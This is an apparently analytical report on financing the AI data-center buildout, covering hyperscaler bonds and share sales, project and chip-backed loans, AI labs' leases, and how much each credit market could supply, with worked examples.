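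The example may suit a developer that has already signed a tenant, but it is a poor guide to the hyperscalers. J.P. Morgan Asset Management reviewed an earnings season in the first half of 2026 and found that investors rewarded higher capex plans only when revenue estimates rose too. Alphabet's results on 28 October had the opposite effect from the one in the example. They showed capex above operating cash flow for a second quarter running, and the shares fell 12.6 percent the next day. Estimates of the intraday loss in market value ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026).

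That is the value of about 20 gigawatts of data centers at $25 million per megawatt. Alphabet's entire 2026 capex plan would pay for only about 5 gigawatts at JPMorgan's November 2025 unit cost. Disappointing advertising revenue contributed to the fall, so investors weren't judging only the data centers.

### Alphabet's $85 billion share issue

On 1 June 2026, Alphabet announced that it would raise up to $80 billion by selling shares, citing "unprecedented customer demand" for computing (Axios, *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout*, 2026). The next day it increased the total to $84.75 billion, which FactSet describes as the largest share sale ever by a listed company. The total reached $90 billion after the banks running the sale used their options to buy more shares, according to *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), an announcement by Alphabet's lawyers,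 Cleary Gottlieb.

Only about $50 billion of this was new money that Alphabet could put toward AI:

| Part of the issue | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares sold to the public | $20.7 billion | General purposes, including AI capex |
| Ordinary shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | $10.0 billion | General purposes, including AI capex |
| Mandatory convertible preferred shares | $19.3 billion | General purposes, including AI capex |
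| Ordinary shares to sell gradually on the market | up to $40.0 billion | Taxes on employees' share awards |

The preferred shares pay a 6.25 percent dividend and convert into ordinary shares after a few years. Until then they resemble a loan, except that Alphabet can't deduct the dividends from its taxable income and never has to repay the principal in cash.

The $40 billion program indirectly helps pay for data centers. Employees owe tax when they receive shares, and Alphabet has been covering that tax with cash. It expected the program to provide about $30 billion for these taxes in 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *Alphabet Raises $80 Billion To Expand AI Infrastructure And Compute Capacity*. Money from the program frees an equal amount of Alphabet's own cash for other uses, including data centers.

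Alphabet sold its shares before investors could also buy shares in the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, which were preparing to go public. FactSet gives this timing as the reason for the sale, and it is a better explanation than the one in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026), which took the sale as a sign of strain, arguing that hyperscalers sell shares only when they have to. Alphabet's savings make that unlikely in its case. New equity also leaves a company more room to borrow later without losing its credit rating.

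Alphabet sold Class A shares for $355.20 each in June, and they closed at $283.82 on 29 October. It would have had to sell 25 percent more shares to raise the same sum at the October price.

JPMorgan's June funding plan included $400 billion of new equity through 2030, and Alphabet raised about an eighth of that in one week. If other hyperscalers followed, companies would not need to borrow the full $4.1 trillion, but their shareholders may object. Meta's shares fell by 5 to 7 percent in June after a report that it was considering a share sale, according to 24/7 Wall St. Phillips reported that by October Meta was creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

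### What borrowing changes for the company

A company can cancel a buyback at any time, but it has to pay interest on schedule. Alphabet's interest expense rose from $261 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.28 billion a year later. The later figure was only about 3 percent of its operating profit, so Alphabet can still easily afford the payments.

Debt also comes due, and a company that can't repay it from cash has to borrow again at whatever rate lenders then charge. The hyperscalers have put this off by selling very long bonds, including a 100-year bond from Alphabet in February, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the debt will outlast most of what it pays for. Computing equipment makes up about 60 percent of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex, up from 43 percent in 2022, and FactSet reports that they expect it to last five or six years. A company that pays for chips with a 30-year bond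 may have to replace them four or five times before it repays the bond.

Credit ratings limit how much these companies can borrow. Rating agencies compare debt with EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Four of the five hyperscalers have total debt of about one year's EBITDA or less, and their debt minus cash is well below the 1 to 1.5 times EBITDA at which a downgrade typically becomes a risk. *Abandon Ship!* (Cembalest, May 2026) found that Oracle was the only one of the five with a higher ratio of net debt to EBITDA than the median large US company. S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- in July, and one more cut would take it out of investment grade. However, these ratios make companies that buy a lot of chips look financially stronger than they are, because EBITDA leaves out depreciation, the accounting charge for equipment wearing out.

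Contracts reduce a company's freedom to cut spending, whether or not it borrows. Alphabet's commitments grew by about a third from June to the end of September, to $1.08 trillion, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The five hyperscalers have also signed about $820 billion of leases, mostly for data centers, that haven't started yet. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years and total almost three times its planned capex for fiscal 2027.

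Alphabet has also promised to cover up to $51 billion of payments if other companies default, in return for the right to take over the data center leases involved. Those companies would be most likely to default when demand for computing was weak, which is also when Alphabet would most want to spend less.

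## Who will borrow, and what secures the debt?

Lenders to the hyperscalers and the chipmaker Nvidia rely on the company's whole business for repayment. Smaller companies mostly can't borrow cheaply that way, so they borrow against a particular data center or batch of chips, along with a customer's promise to pay for using it. Lease payments from AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic also repay a lot of debt owed by other companies.

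In August, JPMorgan expected technology, media and telecom companies to sell $540 billion of bonds in 2026. Hyperscalers accounted for $317 billion of that and data center projects for about $85 billion, 金融界 reported.

| Borrower | Example | What the lender can claim | What repays the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Amazon | No particular asset | All of the company's income |
| Chipmaker | Nvidia | No particular asset | All of its income, mainly from chips |
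| Neocloud | CoreWeave | Chips and customer contracts for some loans, no particular asset for others | Customers' payments for computing |
| Developer or former bitcoin miner | Hut 8 | One data center and its lease | The tenant's rent |
| Company that buys chips for an AI lab | AI XPV Platform | The chips and the lab's lease, often with a supplier's guarantee | The lab's lease payments |

### Corporate debt and project-level debt

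Corporate debt is the simpler of the two. According to *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021* (Mealha, 2026), Amazon sold $37 billion of bonds in a single deal in 2026. The company can spend the money on anything, and all its businesses, including online shopping, help to repay it. If one of its data centers stands empty, Amazon still owes bondholders the full amount.

Project-level debt takes more steps:

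1. A developer finds a site with power and permits, and sets up a special-purpose company that owns this project and nothing else.
2. The special-purpose company signs a long lease with a tenant, often for 15 years.
3. It borrows most of the construction cost and pledges the site, the building and the lease to the lenders. The developer puts in the rest as equity.
4. The tenant moves in and starts paying rent, which covers the interest and gradually repays the debt.
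5. If the original debt was a short construction loan, the company replaces it with a long-term bond once the rent is coming in.

The loans are usually non-recourse, meaning the lenders have no claim on the developer's other assets, so they depend heavily on the tenant's credit rating. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh argues that they couldn't support financing on this scale on their own. When they get their computing through a hyperscaler, lenders can rely on the hyperscaler's credit instead. With a strong tenant, debt often covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost of the building and its power equipment.

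Hyperscalers also use project companies for their own sites. Meta sold 80 percent of Hyperion, a planned data center of about 2 gigawatts in Louisiana that will cost around $30 billion. It is developing the site with the investment firm Blue Owl through a special-purpose company called Beignet Investor, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. Such an arrangement lets a hyperscaler expand without raising the debt ratios that its credit rating depends on, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026). The hyperscaler owes rent instead. Hyperscalers' leases that have yet to start total roughly $820 billion, up from $675 billion at the end of February, according to PIMCO.

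### Nvidia borrows little and guarantees a lot

Nvidia planned to borrow about $20 billion in June and raised the amount to $25 billion after orders reached about $85 billion. It sold the bonds in seven parts, the last maturing in 2056. Nvidia has an AA credit rating and pledged no specific assets as collateral.

Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds mainly to set a benchmark for its cost of credit, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale*, and planned to use some of the proceeds to repay older notes. It didn't need the money to build data centers. In a later quarter it earned $64.9 billion, so the bonds were worth about five weeks of profit at that rate. The sale adds $25 billion to counts of AI borrowing but is weak evidence that chipmakers need debt.

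Nvidia's guarantees matter more to the buildout than its bonds. In August it announced a $105 billion guarantee for PORTS-Pike, a data center campus in Ohio for OpenAI. OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. The guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and computing purchases are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia also agreed in 2025 to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold data center capacity through early 2032, as Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes.

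These promises let weaker companies borrow partly on Nvidia's credit. But Nvidia would most likely have to pay when demand for computing was low, and its own chip sales would probably be falling then too.

### Hut 8's Beacon Point bond

A small developer can borrow on a large tenant's credit, as Hut 8 did with its $4.25 billion bond for Beacon Point, in Texas. Hut 8 is one of several bitcoin miners that have become data center developers because they already controlled sites with large power connections, which new developers can wait years to get.

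A subsidiary, Beacon Point DC LLC, owes the money, and lenders have no claim on Hut 8 itself. The subsidiary pledged nearly all its assets, and its parent company pledged the subsidiary's shares, according to Hut 8 (2026). After a default, lenders could therefore take over the company that holds the lease instead of having to sell the building.

The tenant, which Hut 8 hasn't named, has a credit rating of AA- or higher. It agreed to pay at least $9.8 billion over 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). That averages about $650 million a year. The lease is "triple-net", which means the tenant also pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance, so most of the rent is available to repay lenders.

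The bond pays 6.129 percent interest, or about $260 million a year at first. The subsidiary will start repaying the principal in May 2030 and finish in November 2042. If it makes equal payments over that period, interest and principal will come to about $480 million a year, and the average rent will be about 1.4 times that. The margin would be thinner in the early years if the rent starts low and rises.

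The rent repays the whole bond, so the subsidiary never has to refinance it. Moody's rated the bond Baa2, one step above the lowest investment grade (Hut 8, 2026).

At a loan-to-cost ratio of 95 percent, the project costs about $4.47 billion, of which the owner's stake is about $0.22 billion. At 85 percent, the average in JPMorgan's June note, the subsidiary would have borrowed $3.80 billion and the owner's stake would have been $0.67 billion. The table shows what lenders would lose if they had to sell the project before any debt was repaid.

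| Fall in value from $4.47 billion | Lenders' loss at 95% loan-to-cost | Lenders' loss at 85% loan-to-cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none, but the owner's stake is gone | none |
| 10% | $0.22 billion | none |
| 15% | $0.45 billion | none, but the owner's stake is gone |
| 20% | $0.67 billion | $0.22 billion |
| 30% | $1.12 billion | $0.67 billion |

During construction, however, the project is probably worth less than it has cost. Some of the bond money goes to fees and reserves, which a buyer wouldn't pay for, and a half-built data center is hard to sell. The tenant may also have the right to cancel its lease if the builders are late, a risk that Cleary Gottlieb describes for data center projects in general.

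Once the tenant is paying, the project should be worth more than it cost. Fifteen years of average rent, discounted at the bond's interest rate, are worth about $6.3 billion on the day the lease starts, or almost 1.5 times the debt. This is why lenders could accept such a small stake from the owner. They are relying on the tenant to keep paying, with the building as backup security if it doesn't.

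An owner can also borrow to recover money it has already invested. Hut 8 raised $3.25 billion through an earlier bond for its River Bend site and used about $184 million of the proceeds to reimburse itself (Chowdhry, 2026, *Hut 8*).

### Abilene and dependence on one tenant

J.P. Morgan arranged two construction loans totaling $9.6 billion for the Stargate campus in Abilene. The bank was the sole underwriter, so it took on the risk of not finding other lenders to share them. Borrowers normally refinance construction loans after a few years, at the going interest rate. An increase of one percentage point would add $96 million a year to the interest on $9.6 billion of debt.

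Repaying a loan like this depends on payments between several companies. Oracle rents the Abilene campus and provides its computing capacity to OpenAI. OpenAI's payments help Oracle pay the rent, which repays the loans. Oracle owes the rent even if OpenAI stops paying, so Oracle's credit rating matters to the lenders as much as the quality of the site. S&P cut that rating to the lowest investment grade in July.

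Many other projects also depend on the same two companies. In August, JPMorgan's strategists identified seven new investment-grade data center financings that might come to market, and expected four to be for sites that Oracle is developing with OpenAI. An investor could buy bonds from four special-purpose companies in four different places and still depend on Oracle as the tenant and OpenAI as Oracle's largest AI customer.

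### How CoreWeave borrows with a lower rating

CoreWeave, a neocloud, raised $5.25 billion in April 2026 by selling two kinds of notes. It pledged no assets as security for either, but some of its subsidiaries guaranteed both. The ordinary notes raised $1.75 billion and pay 9.75 percent a year until 2031, according to CoreWeave (2026). Hut 8's subsidiary pays 6.129 percent on debt it will repay over 16 years.

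The other $3.5 billion came from convertible notes, which pay only 1.75 percent interest. In return, holders can exchange each $1,000 note for about 8.36 shares (CoreWeave, 2026). Those shares were worth $769 in April, when the price was $92. Converting makes sense once the price passes $119.60. At $150 a share, the holder would get $1,254 of stock. If the price never passes $119.60, CoreWeave has to repay the $1,000 in 2032.

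The convertible notes save CoreWeave $280 million a year in interest compared with the ordinary notes' rate. It spent $430.5 million, about 18 months of that saving, on contracts with banks that protect its shareholders from dilution until the share price reaches $230. The combined interest rate on the $5.25 billion was about 4.4 percent, which understates the cost of CoreWeave's borrowing because buyers of the convertible notes accepted lower interest in return for a chance to own its shares. They soon bought another $500 million of the notes, according to Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $4 billion convertible senior notes offering*.

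CoreWeave raised the $5.25 billion for general purposes, including repaying older debt, so some of it may not have paid for anything new. CoreWeave also holds many of its chips and customer contracts in separate subsidiaries, which have pledged them as collateral for other loans. Noteholders can expect money from those subsidiaries only after the lenders on those loans have been repaid.

### AI labs' leases support other companies' debt

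Anthropic's suppliers and landlords have borrowed nearly $50 billion to provide it with chips and data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year.

A special-purpose company called AI XPV Platform arranged to borrow $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, so they never lend far ahead of the equipment they could seize.

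The debt has three layers. The safest $6 billion pays one percentage point more than US government bonds, and the next $24 billion pays 5.75 percent. Broadcom, which profits when companies deploy more TPUs, has promised to cover losses on these two layers, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The last $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5 percent.

Five other projects are borrowing $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic. Their tenant is Fluidstack, a neocloud, which will provide the space to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The bond for one of the five, Hut 8's River Bend, pays 6.192 percent, while the debt for Lake Mariner, a project by the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf, pays 7.75 percent. River Bend has a 15-year lease and Lake Mariner's first lease lasts ten years, which may explain part of the difference.

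Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. The deals show that lenders will provide very large sums for a young company's use. But Broadcom guarantees all but 13 percent of the chip debt, so the deals are better evidence of confidence in Broadcom and Google than in Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, the chip company and all five data centers would need support from those two guarantors at about the same time.

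### How companies borrow against chips

A loan against chips works much like a loan for a building. A neocloud signs a contract with a customer and sets up a subsidiary to buy the chips. The subsidiary borrows in stages, pledges the chips and the contract as collateral, and repays the loan from the customer's payments. CoreWeave says its $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 was the first of these to get an investment-grade rating. Contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion support the loan, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).

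The customer's credit strongly affects the price of the debt. In the table, SOFR is a benchmark interest rate that changes daily. *CoreWeave's New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt* (The Energy Mag) gives the terms of CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan, and *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives Lambda's terms.

| Loan | Who pays for the computing | Interest rate |
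|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, $8.5 billion | Meta | SOFR + 2.25%, or about 5.9% fixed |
| CoreWeave, $3.1 billion | Two customers without investment-grade ratings | SOFR + 4.50% |
| Lambda, $1.0 billion | Two investment-grade customers | 6.78% fixed |

The two CoreWeave loans finance similar equipment for the same company, but the one without a highly rated customer costs 2.25 percentage points more, or about $70 million a year on $3.1 billion. CoreWeave also pays much less to borrow against Meta's contracts than on its own unsecured notes.

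Chips are weaker collateral than buildings because they lose value sooner. A data center can last for decades, while Cleary Gottlieb puts the average life of an AI chip at around seven years and reports that some people think it could be only three. Faster new chips make old ones less valuable even if they still work. Data center chips also fail at a rate of roughly 9 percent a year, according to *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026), so a lender that takes over a cluster needs skilled people to keep it running. If xAI defaults on a $5 billion debt deal, its lenders have the right to take over its Colossus cluster and rent it out until they have their money back.

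Nvidia and its customers' lenders disagree about the chips' useful life. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in October that they would stay useful for seven to eight years, while most lenders assume four, according to Blake's *Nvidia AI Chips Pitched as Collateral in SpaceX Debt Deal* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) found that banks and investors generally value the chips lower than Nvidia does. In some deals Nvidia offers to cover up to 25 percent of the value the chips are supposed to keep.

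The disagreement matters most when a loan lasts longer than the customer's contract. In August, CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years against contracts that last about three years on average (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). The loan covers 70 percent of the chips' cost, and CoreWeave guarantees it (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*).

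Suppose a company borrows on similar terms to buy $1 billion of chips and repays the $700 million loan in five equal yearly installments. If the chips lose value steadily over either four or eight years, the loan and the collateral compare like this:

| End of year | Loan remaining | Chip value, four-year life | Chip value, eight-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $560 million | $750 million | $875 million |
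| 2 | $420 million | $500 million | $750 million |
| 3 | $280 million | $250 million | $625 million |
| 4 | $140 million | $0 | $500 million |

When a three-year contract ends, the company still owes $280 million. If the chips last eight years, they are worth more than twice that at this point, and another customer should be easy to find. If they last four years, selling them wouldn't repay the loan, and the lender would have to rely on CoreWeave's guarantee. Lenders can avoid this by making the loan no longer than the contract or by asking for faster repayment.

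SpaceX, which also runs Elon Musk's AI business, is using a lease with stricter terms. Another company buys Nvidia chips with a $43 billion loan and leases them to SpaceX for quarterly payments over five years, according to *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026). The "hell-or-high-water" lease requires SpaceX to keep paying even if it no longer wants the chips. SpaceX also puts in 15 percent in cash before the lenders put in their money, which gives them a cushion in the early years. Some lenders worried that SpaceX might send the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess them.

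### From buildings to chips

JPMorgan's strategists expect growth in the industry's capital spending to slow sharply, and perhaps stop, by early 2028. They also expect the financing to shift toward chips. They think companies may need four times as much financing for chips as for power by 2031, 东方财富网 reported in November.

The different lifetimes of chips and buildings help explain the shift. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example of a 200-megawatt campus, the building and power equipment cost $2.6 billion and the computing equipment cost $5.6 billion. If the owner replaces the computing equipment every five years at the same price, it will spend $16.8 billion on it during a 15-year lease, more than six times the cost of everything else.

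The same campus needs only $0.4 billion of extra power equipment, so its computing equipment costs 14 times as much. JPMorgan's ratio is only four to one, probably because its power figure includes new power plants as well as grid connections. JPMorgan may instead expect companies to buy many of their chips with cash.

The market for chip loans is still small compared with the borrowing implied by the $4.1 trillion estimate. Chicago Booth estimates that specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets. JPMorgan's June figures imply about $2 trillion of borrowing for chips and hardware, much of it through ordinary corporate bonds. But single deals are now as large as that $35 billion total, and the loans for Anthropic's and SpaceX's chips come to $77.5 billion.

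Chip lenders also have to make new loans more often. To keep $1 trillion of debt outstanding, they would have to lend about $400 billion a year if borrowers repaid each loan evenly over five years. For building loans repaid evenly over 15 years, the figure would be about $130 billion a year.

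## Which credit markets are expected to supply the money?

JPMorgan expects high-grade bonds to supply about half of the $4.1 trillion and private lenders about a third. Riskier bonds and loans, along with securities that pay investors from data center rents, make up the rest. The high-grade bond market is big enough that supplying its share looks difficult but possible. The private credit market is much smaller, and private lenders would have to lend AI companies about 70 percent as much as all the private credit outstanding today.

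### High-grade bonds: $2.1 trillion

A hyperscaler can sell a high-grade bond in a day. It hires several banks, which tell investors roughly what spread to expect and then collect orders. If orders far exceed the amount on offer, the banks narrow the spread before setting the final price and dividing up the bonds. The company usually registers the bonds with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, so that anyone can own them.

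Index funds buy the bonds on a published list, such as the Bloomberg US Corporate Index, in proportion to how much debt each company has outstanding. When a company borrows more, these funds buy more of its bonds, whether or not the price is attractive. Insurers and pension funds choose their bonds, and many want long maturities because they owe annuities and pensions decades from now. Insurers also prefer high ratings because regulators make them hold more capital against lower-rated bonds. Jackson and Liu warn that American demand for long corporate bonds is fairly narrow, so hyperscalers have to offer noticeably wider spreads on their longest debt.

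Most funds and insurers also limit how much of any one company's debt they will hold. In October 2025, JPMorgan analysts already linked 14 percent of the bank's US high-grade index to AI, more than the 11.7 percent from US banks, according to Bloomberg's *At $1.2 Trillion, More High-Grade Debt Now Tied to AI Than Banks* (2025). Their broad list of 75 companies included Apple and the electric utility Duke Energy. Jackson and Liu expect the five hyperscalers alone to approach 10 percent of the US high-grade market by 2030.

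JPMorgan estimated in August that hyperscalers could sell another $1.7 trillion of bonds before investors worried about concentration, which allows for a larger share than that. The Information cites estimates that add up to a high-grade market of about $11.5 trillion, so the new bonds alone would make up 13 percent of the market once they were added. According to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI*, the bank argued that insurers hadn't reached their limits for these companies and that the market was far less concentrated than in earlier credit cycles.

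Borrowing $2.1 trillion over five years means $420 billion a year, a quarter of the $1.67 trillion of bonds that highly rated companies sold internationally in 2025, according to ICMA's *International Corporate Investment Grade Volume Q2 2026* (2026). Many of those bonds replaced maturing ones, so the market's growth is a stricter comparison. SIFMA's *US Corporate Bonds Statistics* (2026) puts all US corporate bonds at $11.5 trillion at the end of 2025, up 3.5 percent, or about $390 billion, in a year. AI companies would need slightly more than that every year for construction alone, so either the market has to grow faster or other companies have to borrow less. Growth does seem to be speeding up, as ICMA's figures for the first half of 2026 are 35 percent higher than a year earlier.

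### Bonds that the main index leaves out

Companies instead sell many data center bonds under Rule 144A, a US securities rule from 1990. Investment banks buy the bonds and immediately resell them to institutions with at least $100 million invested. The companies don't register the bonds, and they can disclose much less than in a public sale. Some promise to register their bonds later. Bankers call bonds without that promise "144A-for-life".

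The Information reported in mid-2026 that data center developers and neoclouds had raised $71.9 billion through 26 of these sales since May 2025. Many of them couldn't easily have borrowed elsewhere, because banks that make construction loans prefer developers with a track record. David de Boltz, a JPMorgan banker, also said some 144A deals let the borrower cover 90 to 95 percent of a project's cost, compared with 60 to 80 percent for a typical project loan. On a $1 billion data center, the owner would put in $50 million to $100 million instead of $200 million to $400 million.

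Buyers mainly want a long lease with a strong tenant. Bisnow's *Wall Street Is Funding The AI Build-Out With Bonds* found that insurers and pension funds were the target buyers for the longest of these bonds, including those for Meta's Hyperion campus, which mature in 2049. Most offerings carry a rating from at least one major agency. In July, BlackRock brought to market a $12.3 billion bond that also relies on Meta's lease payments, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* (2026).

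The Bloomberg US Corporate Index excludes 144A-for-life bonds, although the broader US Universal Index includes them. Funds that track the narrower index have no reason to buy them, and some other investors' rules forbid private placements. This limits how much of this debt borrowers can sell.

The exclusion also makes investors' exposure look smaller than it is. Suppose an insurer owns $2 billion of Meta's ordinary bonds and $1 billion of bonds that depend on rent Meta pays. A count based on the index would show $2 billion at risk if Meta got into trouble, when the true figure is $3 billion.

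Individual savers can't buy these bonds directly, but some own them through funds. At the end of March, the Pimco Income Fund held $4.2 billion of the Hyperion bonds, or 1.88 percent of its portfolio. About a third of the fund's assets are in share classes sold to ordinary investors, so their portion is roughly $1.4 billion.

### Borrowing in other currencies

JPMorgan expected hyperscalers to sell bonds worth $100 billion outside the United States in 2026, two-fifths of their total for the year. Their sales by early July included $14 billion of bonds in Canadian dollars and €14.5 billion in euros, according to *How to invest in the swathe of AI-related debt* (Hawker, 2026).

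Alphabet's £1 billion bond of February 2026 shows why companies look abroad. It matures in 100 years, and no major technology company had sold a bond that long since Motorola in 1997. Investors ordered nearly ten times the amount on offer. Alphabet pays about 1.2 percentage points more than the British government pays on ten-year debt, which adds about £12 million a year in interest.

Pension funds and insurers were the main buyers. A very long bond is useful to them because its price is sensitive to interest rates, as is the present value of the pensions they owe. If a 100-year bond pays 6 percent and market yields rise to 7 percent, its price falls by about 14 percent, twice as much as a ten-year bond's. That is a risk for most investors, but for a pension fund it roughly offsets a similar fall in the value of its obligations.

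A £1 billion bond is tiny compared with $2.1 trillion, though. A company that spends mostly dollars may also have to pay to protect itself against currency movements. Jackson and Liu call foreign borrowing sensible but also see it as a tacit admission that the dollar bond market can't comfortably absorb everything the hyperscalers want to sell.

### Alternative capital: $1.4 trillion

Private lenders are mostly investment firms, such as Apollo, Blackstone, KKR and Blue Owl. A borrower negotiates with one firm or a small group, and the lenders usually keep the loan instead of selling it.

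Private credit firms get much of their money from insurance. Apollo and KKR own insurers, and Blackstone has a partnership with a large one (Fortune, 2025). Customers pay premiums for annuities, which promise an income in retirement, and the investment firms put that money into high-grade bonds and loans that they arrange themselves. Pension funds and wealthy individuals also invest in private credit funds, some of which lock up investors' money for five to ten years.

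Private credit suits complicated deals. An insurer that won't owe an annuity for 20 years doesn't need to be able to sell a loan next week, so it can accept unusual terms in return for more interest. Even highly rated companies have long paid extra to borrow privately, according to Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit*. In return, the borrower gets terms that fit the project. Anthropic's chip financing, for example, is paid out in about 16 stages as the machines arrive. With an ordinary bond, the borrower would receive all the money on the first day and pay interest on cash it couldn't use yet.

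Private lenders may also get business because the public markets are filling up. Cleary Gottlieb quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that saturation and limits on exposure to single companies will become "somewhat more binding in coming years".

The $1.4 trillion is only the remainder in JPMorgan's funding table, though, and the evidence that private lenders could supply that much is weak.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has put the private credit market at about $2 trillion, according to AllMind's *JPMorgan CEO Says Private Credit Likely Isn’t a Systemic Risk*. To add $1.4 trillion of AI loans by the end of 2030 without cutting other lending, the market would have to grow by about 11 percent a year, with all the growth going to AI. Lenders would probably not want that much in one industry. If they kept AI loans to a fifth of their portfolios, the market would have to reach $7 trillion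 to hold the same $1.4 trillion.

This comparison may be too harsh. Definitions of private credit vary, and Dimon's figure probably omits much of what insurers lend from their own accounts. The boundary between markets is also unclear. The Hyperion bonds have an A+ rating and trade under Rule 144A, so they could count as high-grade bonds. But PIMCO alone bought about $18 billion of the $27 billion and passed some on to its funds and partners, which is closer to a private deal. The bonds pay 6.6 percent, about a percentage point more than Meta's ordinary bonds, which adds roughly $270 million a year in interest on the full amount. If JPMorgan counts deals like this as high-grade bonds, private lenders will have supplied more than the forecast shows for them.

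There are signs that more private money will come. In August, Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR that aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI computing (Almazora, 2026, *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds*). That is over a third of $1.4 trillion, but it is a target, and some of the money could be equity or come from bonds that the strategists have already counted elsewhere in their estimate.

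Private lenders also face limits. Some investors worry about how much AI risk these firms have taken on, and Bisnow links those fears to a March sell-off that left Blue Owl's shares down more than 30 percent for the year. Chase lists other concerns about private credit, including opaque ratings and weaker protections for lenders. Dimon expects insurance regulators to demand stricter ratings or lower valuations. Insurers would then have to hold more capital against private loans, leaving them less to lend.

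In November 2025, JPMorgan's strategists suggested that governments could help private credit fill the gap. InvestmentNews doesn't report how much help they expected or what form it would take. A government could lend directly, or it could guarantee loans, which would attract private money but leave taxpayers with the losses if borrowers defaulted.

The US government has so far offered some help with land. The Air Force has proposed AI data centers on three bases in Alaska, and the Army was negotiating with the investment firm Carlyle and the developer CyrusOne over sites in Texas and Utah, according to *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem* (Callahan, 2026). Land with access to power can make a project possible, but the developer still has to raise the money to build.

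### Leveraged finance: $350 billion

Companies sell high-yield bonds much as they sell high-grade ones, but buyers ask for more protection, such as a claim on the data center or limits on further borrowing. Banks arrange leveraged loans, which usually have an interest rate that moves with the market, and sell them to loan funds. So far, AI companies have relied almost entirely on bonds. JPMorgan counted only about $5 billion of leveraged loans among AI and data center borrowers in August.

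High-yield mutual funds are important buyers, and it is less of a problem in the high-yield market that some indexes exclude 144A bonds. MSCI, for instance, bars bonds without registration rights from its high-grade indexes but allows them in its high-yield ones. A former bitcoin miner can therefore sell unregistered high-yield bonds to funds that follow those indexes.

JPMorgan raised its five-year forecast from $150 billion to $350 billion between November and June. Press coverage doesn't give a reason, but borrowing had outpaced the earlier forecast, which averaged $30 billion a year. US companies sold $26.6 billion of high-yield bonds for AI infrastructure in the first four months of 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026). At that pace they would sell about $80 billion in a year, compared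 with an average of $70 billion a year in the new forecast.

Higher loan-to-cost ratios probably contributed too. A developer that borrows 90 percent of a project's cost instead of 70 percent needs almost 30 percent more debt for the same building.

The largest AI-related high-yield bond in dollars by that spring raised $5.7 billion to build two data centers in Indiana. It was sold by Meridian, a venture between Fluidstack and an arm of the investment firm Coatue, and investors ordered more than three times the amount sold. Companies would need about 12 deals of $5.7 billion each year to borrow $70 billion annually.

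The wider high-yield market could absorb this borrowing. High-yield companies sold $473 billion of bonds in 2025, according to ICMA's *International Corporate High Yield Volume Q2 2026* (2026). If sales stayed at that level, AI borrowers would account for about 15 percent of them. A bigger risk is that investors lose interest. De Boltz told The Information that data center debt had returned 10 to 11 percent in the first part of 2026, and that buyers might pull back if returns fell to 4 or 5 percent. Much of that return came from rising bond prices, and prices can't rise indefinitely.

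### Structured products: $300 billion

Once a data center is finished and has tenants, its owner can sell securities that pay investors from the rent. The owner moves the building and its leases into a special-purpose company, which sells senior and junior notes. Each month or quarter, the rent pays the running costs, then the senior noteholders, then the junior noteholders, and the owner keeps what is left.

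Suppose a group of data centers earns $100 million a year in rent. The company has sold $600 million of senior notes at 5.5 percent interest and $150 million of junior notes at 8 percent. Leaving aside repayments of principal, the money would go to:

| $ million a year | All space rented | Rent falls 20% | Rent falls 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 100 | 80 | 65 |
| Running costs | 40 | 38 | 36 |
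| Senior holders (owed 33) | 33 | 33 | 29 |
| Junior holders (owed 12) | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Owner | 15 | 0 | 0 |

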